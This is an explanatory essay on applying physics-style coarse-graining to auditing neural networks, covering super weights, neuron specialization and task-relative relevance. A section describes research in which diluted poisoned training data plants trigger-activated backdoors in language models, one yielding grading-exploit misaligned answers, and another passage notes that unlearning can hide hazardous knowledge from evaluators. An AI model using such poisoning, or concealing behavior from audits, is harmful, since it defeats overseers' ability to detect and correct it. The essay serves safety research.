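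Coarse-graining a network also needs a stopping point, because too much of it would leave only noise. Greenspan and colleagues therefore start from an observable, such as accuracy on a task or the rate of some unsafe behavior, and a tolerance for error. The procedure should return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance, and a limit on the influence of everything it left out.

### The bound they hope for

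The central aim is *separation of scales*. The strong form requires that, once the coarse description is fixed, no change confined to the discarded part of the network can alter the observable by more than a stated amount ε. This resembles Woodward's conditional irrelevance, with a numerical bound added. A weaker, probabilistic form requires only that large effects be unlikely. The strong form would let an auditor ignore the discarded part even if somebody had deliberately hidden something in it.

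A correct bound can still be useless. Suppose each of a network's 50 layers can at most double the size of a disturbance. The bound then allows growth by a factor of up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, which rules out nothing of interest. In a magnet, irrelevant changes shrink with every renormalization step, so the limit on their influence keeps getting tighter. A useful bound for networks needs some similar reason for disturbances to shrink.

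Greenspan and colleagues expect to prove separation of scales first in toy models trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy, and then to build a general tool for real networks. They say the guarantees may weaken in realistic settings and the tool may need too much compute for the largest models. In the meantime, researchers can disturb the supposedly irrelevant directions and check whether the observable stays within its tolerance, although this covers only the disturbances they try.

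If the observable does move, the researcher may have chosen the wrong scale, put the cutoff in the wrong place or measured relevance in a way that does not suit the computation. The fourth possibility is a *dangerously irrelevant* feature, which shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behavior. Physicists know such cases. In more than four dimensions, a magnet's energy near its critical point is roughly

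½tm² + ¼um⁴,

where m is the magnetization and t is negative below the critical temperature. The coupling u is irrelevant in the RG sense. But the energy is lowest at m = √(−t/u), so if t is −0.01, the magnetization is 0.1 for u = 1 and 1 for u = 0.01. If one sets u to zero because it is small, the energy has no minimum and the formula gives no answer at all.

### What the parts of a system share

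A gas also suggests keeping the details that carry information about distant parts of the system. In a gas at equilibrium, one can learn almost nothing about a distant corner from the motion of the molecules in another, except its temperature. Koch-Janusz and Ringel applied this idea by training hidden units to be informative about a distant environment. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns it into a definition that does not involve distance.

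Divide a system into parts X₁ and X₂. A variable Λ is a *natural latent* over them if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the parts are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

The second condition is redundancy, which means that each part alone determines Λ. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks, although redundancy holds only approximately because each chunk's energy fluctuates slightly.

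Wentworth and Lorell also discuss a coin of unknown bias that someone flips in two batches of 1,000. Each batch is a part. Suppose every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The table compares three variables that could summarize the flips.

| Variable | Does it make the batches independent? | Does each batch determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every flip in the first batch | Yes | No, the second batch does not reveal their order |
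| Whether most flips in the first batch were heads | No, 900 heads in one batch still suggests about 900 in the other | Nearly, the two batches disagree about 1.8% of the time |
| The coin's bias | Yes | Nearly, to within about 0.016 |

The first variable keeps too much detail and the second keeps too little. The bias is the best of the three, and longer batches would bring it closer to meeting both conditions.

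Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that makes the parts independent also determines any variable that is redundant across them, because the first variable must contain all the information the parts share. A natural latent has both properties, so it is the smallest summary that makes the parts independent. Suppose two people make the same predictions about a system and divide it into the same parts, but use different variables to explain how the parts are related. If the first person's variable is a natural latent, it must be a function of the second person's. This guarantee requires redundancy because the second person could use X₁ or X₂ alone as the explanation, and the first person's variable would have to be a function of each one separately. If the conditions hold only approximately, so do the results.

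Natural latents partly answer the complaint that coarse-graining reflects the choices of the person doing it. But they do not always exist, and people first have to agree on how to divide the system into parts. Hidden neurons have no distance between them to suggest a division. Passages of text are a more promising choice. The topic of a document might then qualify as a natural latent, since nearly every paragraph reveals it. A password that appears in only one paragraph would not qualify, however much depended on it, because the definition selects information that is widely shared. This is a limitation for auditors, who may be looking for something stored in one place.

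### Small parts with large effects

Removing one molecule from a mole of gas has a negligible effect, because even the fastest molecule has only about 40 times the average energy, or less than 10⁻²² of the total. But Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing a single well-chosen weight, which they called a super weight, can destroy a language model's ability to write text, even when the model has billions of weights. Perplexity rose about a thousandfold, and accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing.

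The follow-up *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that single weights are critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two fully open models. In two models, however, removing the largest-magnitude weights had no effect. Researchers find the critical weights through the unusually large activations they produce, so sorting weights by size would not identify them.

Nearly every arrangement of molecules with a given energy and volume has the same pressure, so a physicist can predict the pressure by assuming that the actual arrangement is typical. Trained weights, by contrast, are very atypical. Randomly reassigning the velocities in a gas among its molecules would not change its temperature or pressure. Shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained network would preserve their histogram, and therefore their average and spread, but the network would almost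 certainly stop working because, as in the layered composite, the arrangement matters as well as the amounts.

A rough calculation shows how unusual a trained network's weights are. Suppose an untrained network's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions were independent coin tosses. The chance that it got them all right would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the same as the chance of finding 1,000 independent molecules in the left half of their box. Real untrained networks give correlated answers, so the true figure is different, but drawing weights at random is still very unlikely to produce a working language model. A better comparison is to define the macro-state by low loss and ask what is typical among the weights that achieve it, although two networks with the same average loss can still respond differently to rare inputs.

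Directions in activation space raise the same problem. Principal component analysis, a common way to simplify activations, keeps the directions of greatest variance. Suppose activations have components along two directions, and the output adds these components with different weights.

| Direction | Standard deviation of the activation | Weight in the output | Standard deviation of its contribution |
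|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.1 | 50 | 5 |

If the two are independent, keeping only the first direction preserves 99.99% of the variance in the activations and loses 96% of the variance in the output. Greenspan and colleagues treat low-variance directions as possible signs of detail that a network ignores. That inference is safe only if later layers do not amplify them. Weight matrices give a related warning. Max Staats, Matthias Thamm and Bernd Rosenow argued in 2025 that the small singular values of a transformer's weight matrices, which many compression methods discard first, matter too. (A singular value is the factor by which a matrix stretches inputs in a particular direction.)

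### Neurons with particular jobs

The molecules of a pure gas are interchangeable, so losing one barely changes the gas's average properties. Neurons seem to be more specialized. Interpretability researchers had largely given up on studying them individually, because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In 2026 several groups reported that this was too pessimistic.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He warns that these numbers depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

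Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

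The finding may not extend to every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components give more complete and more understandable explanations of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, than neurons do.

If neurons have specific functions, they are easier to study but harder to average over. Leaving out the "John" neuron removes a specific function, though the remaining neurons often replace it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

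Testing neurons one at a time is risky because they share work in this way. Suppose a network can recall a fact using any one of three neurons. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant, but removing all three erases the fact. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 167 billion groups of three, far too many to test.

Combined changes can also do something that none of them does alone. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. Two vectors each steered the model well towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. A single vector could steer towards four different tasks depending on its length. We therefore can't limit the combined effect of small changes just by adding up the limits on their separate effects.

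Most neurons contribute little at any given moment. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups raised the loss by only 2.9%. In this model, an activation's size is therefore a fairly good guide to whether it can be discarded. Tigges and colleagues also found that stronger activations are more important and easier to describe.

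The neurons they switched off differ from token to token, however, so the result does not mean that one could delete 92% of the neurons permanently. A gas has one coarse-graining map for all its micro-states, but here one has to run the network to find out which neurons to keep. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same test to 23 open models and allowed the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so the larger models still had longer descriptions.

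A small average rise in loss can also hide a large rise on a few tokens. For a model with a loss of 2, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058 per token. If the whole increase came from 1% of the tokens, their loss would rise by 5.8, and the model would give the correct token about 1/330 of its former probability.

### Poisoned data that works when diluted

Whether a detail matters can also depend on what surrounds it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this for training data. They told a language model to always answer in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and when they trained a copy of the original model on them, it never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

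Clarke and colleagues then mixed the same lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Mentioning Michael now triggered a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular cue. Training for as long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the extra training steps were not the cause. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4% of the answers were in German.

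Three other experiments had the same pattern. The first three rows of the table are for Qwen3-8B and the last is for a small image classifier. All percentages are for prompts or images that contain the trigger.

| Poisoned data | Trigger | Behavior measured | Without the clean data | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to use German | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
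| Bird names no longer in use | The name Michael | A 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that exploit a grading rule | An instruction to pass the grading script | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits from 0 to 4 labelled as 7 | A white patch | Reading 5, 6, 8 or 9 as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on ridge regression, which fits data while keeping the coefficients small. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works. Let the presence of the number task have strength 1, the presence of the trigger have strength ⅓, and their coefficients be a and b. In the poisoned examples the two always occur together, so fitting the behavior requires only that

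a + b/3 = 1.

The smallest coefficients that satisfy this are a = 0.9 and b = 0.3. The task then accounts for 0.9 of the behavior and the trigger for only 0.1, so a question about something else that mentions Michael produces little of the behavior. Adding the clean examples, which contain the task without the behavior, forces a towards zero. b must then rise to 3, and the trigger accounts for all of the behavior.

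The poisoned examples are identical in both cases, so no measurement of them alone could show how much they will matter. A company that tested suspicious data by training a model only on that data would have judged the number lists harmless.

The effect has limits. It requires a minimum number of poisoned examples, and Clarke and colleagues tested it with small models and datasets they had designed. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. The experiments also concern what can be left out of a training set rather than what can be left out of a finished network.

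### Relevance to a task

A defender of the analogy with physics can reply that size was never the right criterion. In the RG, an irrelevant coupling may start out much larger than a relevant one. One can likewise define a network's irrelevant details by their effect. A detail is irrelevant if removing it changes a chosen observable, such as the probability of a correct answer, by no more than a set tolerance on average over a set of inputs. Greenspan and colleagues include an observable and a tolerance in their procedure for this reason, and add that a feature may be relevant to one class of behaviors and not to another.

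This definition deals with several of the difficulties. It keeps a super weight, whatever its magnitude, because removing it ruins almost any observable. In the example with two directions, it keeps the second, which contributes five times as much to the output as the first. It also shows that the three neurons that compensate for one another can't all be discarded, provided all the supposedly irrelevant neurons are removed together.

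However, the resulting macro-description holds only for the observable and the inputs used to find it. For example, neither of the two models that Clarke and colleagues trained on number lists answered in German on prompts without the name Michael. If X is the rate of German answers and D leaves out Michael, the difference between the models' weights is irrelevant under the definition, even though only one of them has a backdoor. Intervention tests have the same weakness when a fault is rare.

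The choice of observable can be just as misleading. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, even though the models scored badly on questions about it. Someone who used those scores to decide what to leave out would have omitted the part of the network that an attacker might restore.

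Task-relative relevance suits some purposes much better than others. It suits a model that only sorts invoices, because a company can collect inputs similar to nearly everything the model will receive. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people took up interpretability partly to anticipate problems in situations nobody had foreseen, and by definition those situations are missing from D.

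Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless moved towards narrower questions. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to immediate safety problems, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write out, and to describing models at different levels of abstraction. When researchers investigate why a model took one harmful action, the observable and the input are already fixed, so they can test which details mattered in that case without having to show that the same details will matter in others.
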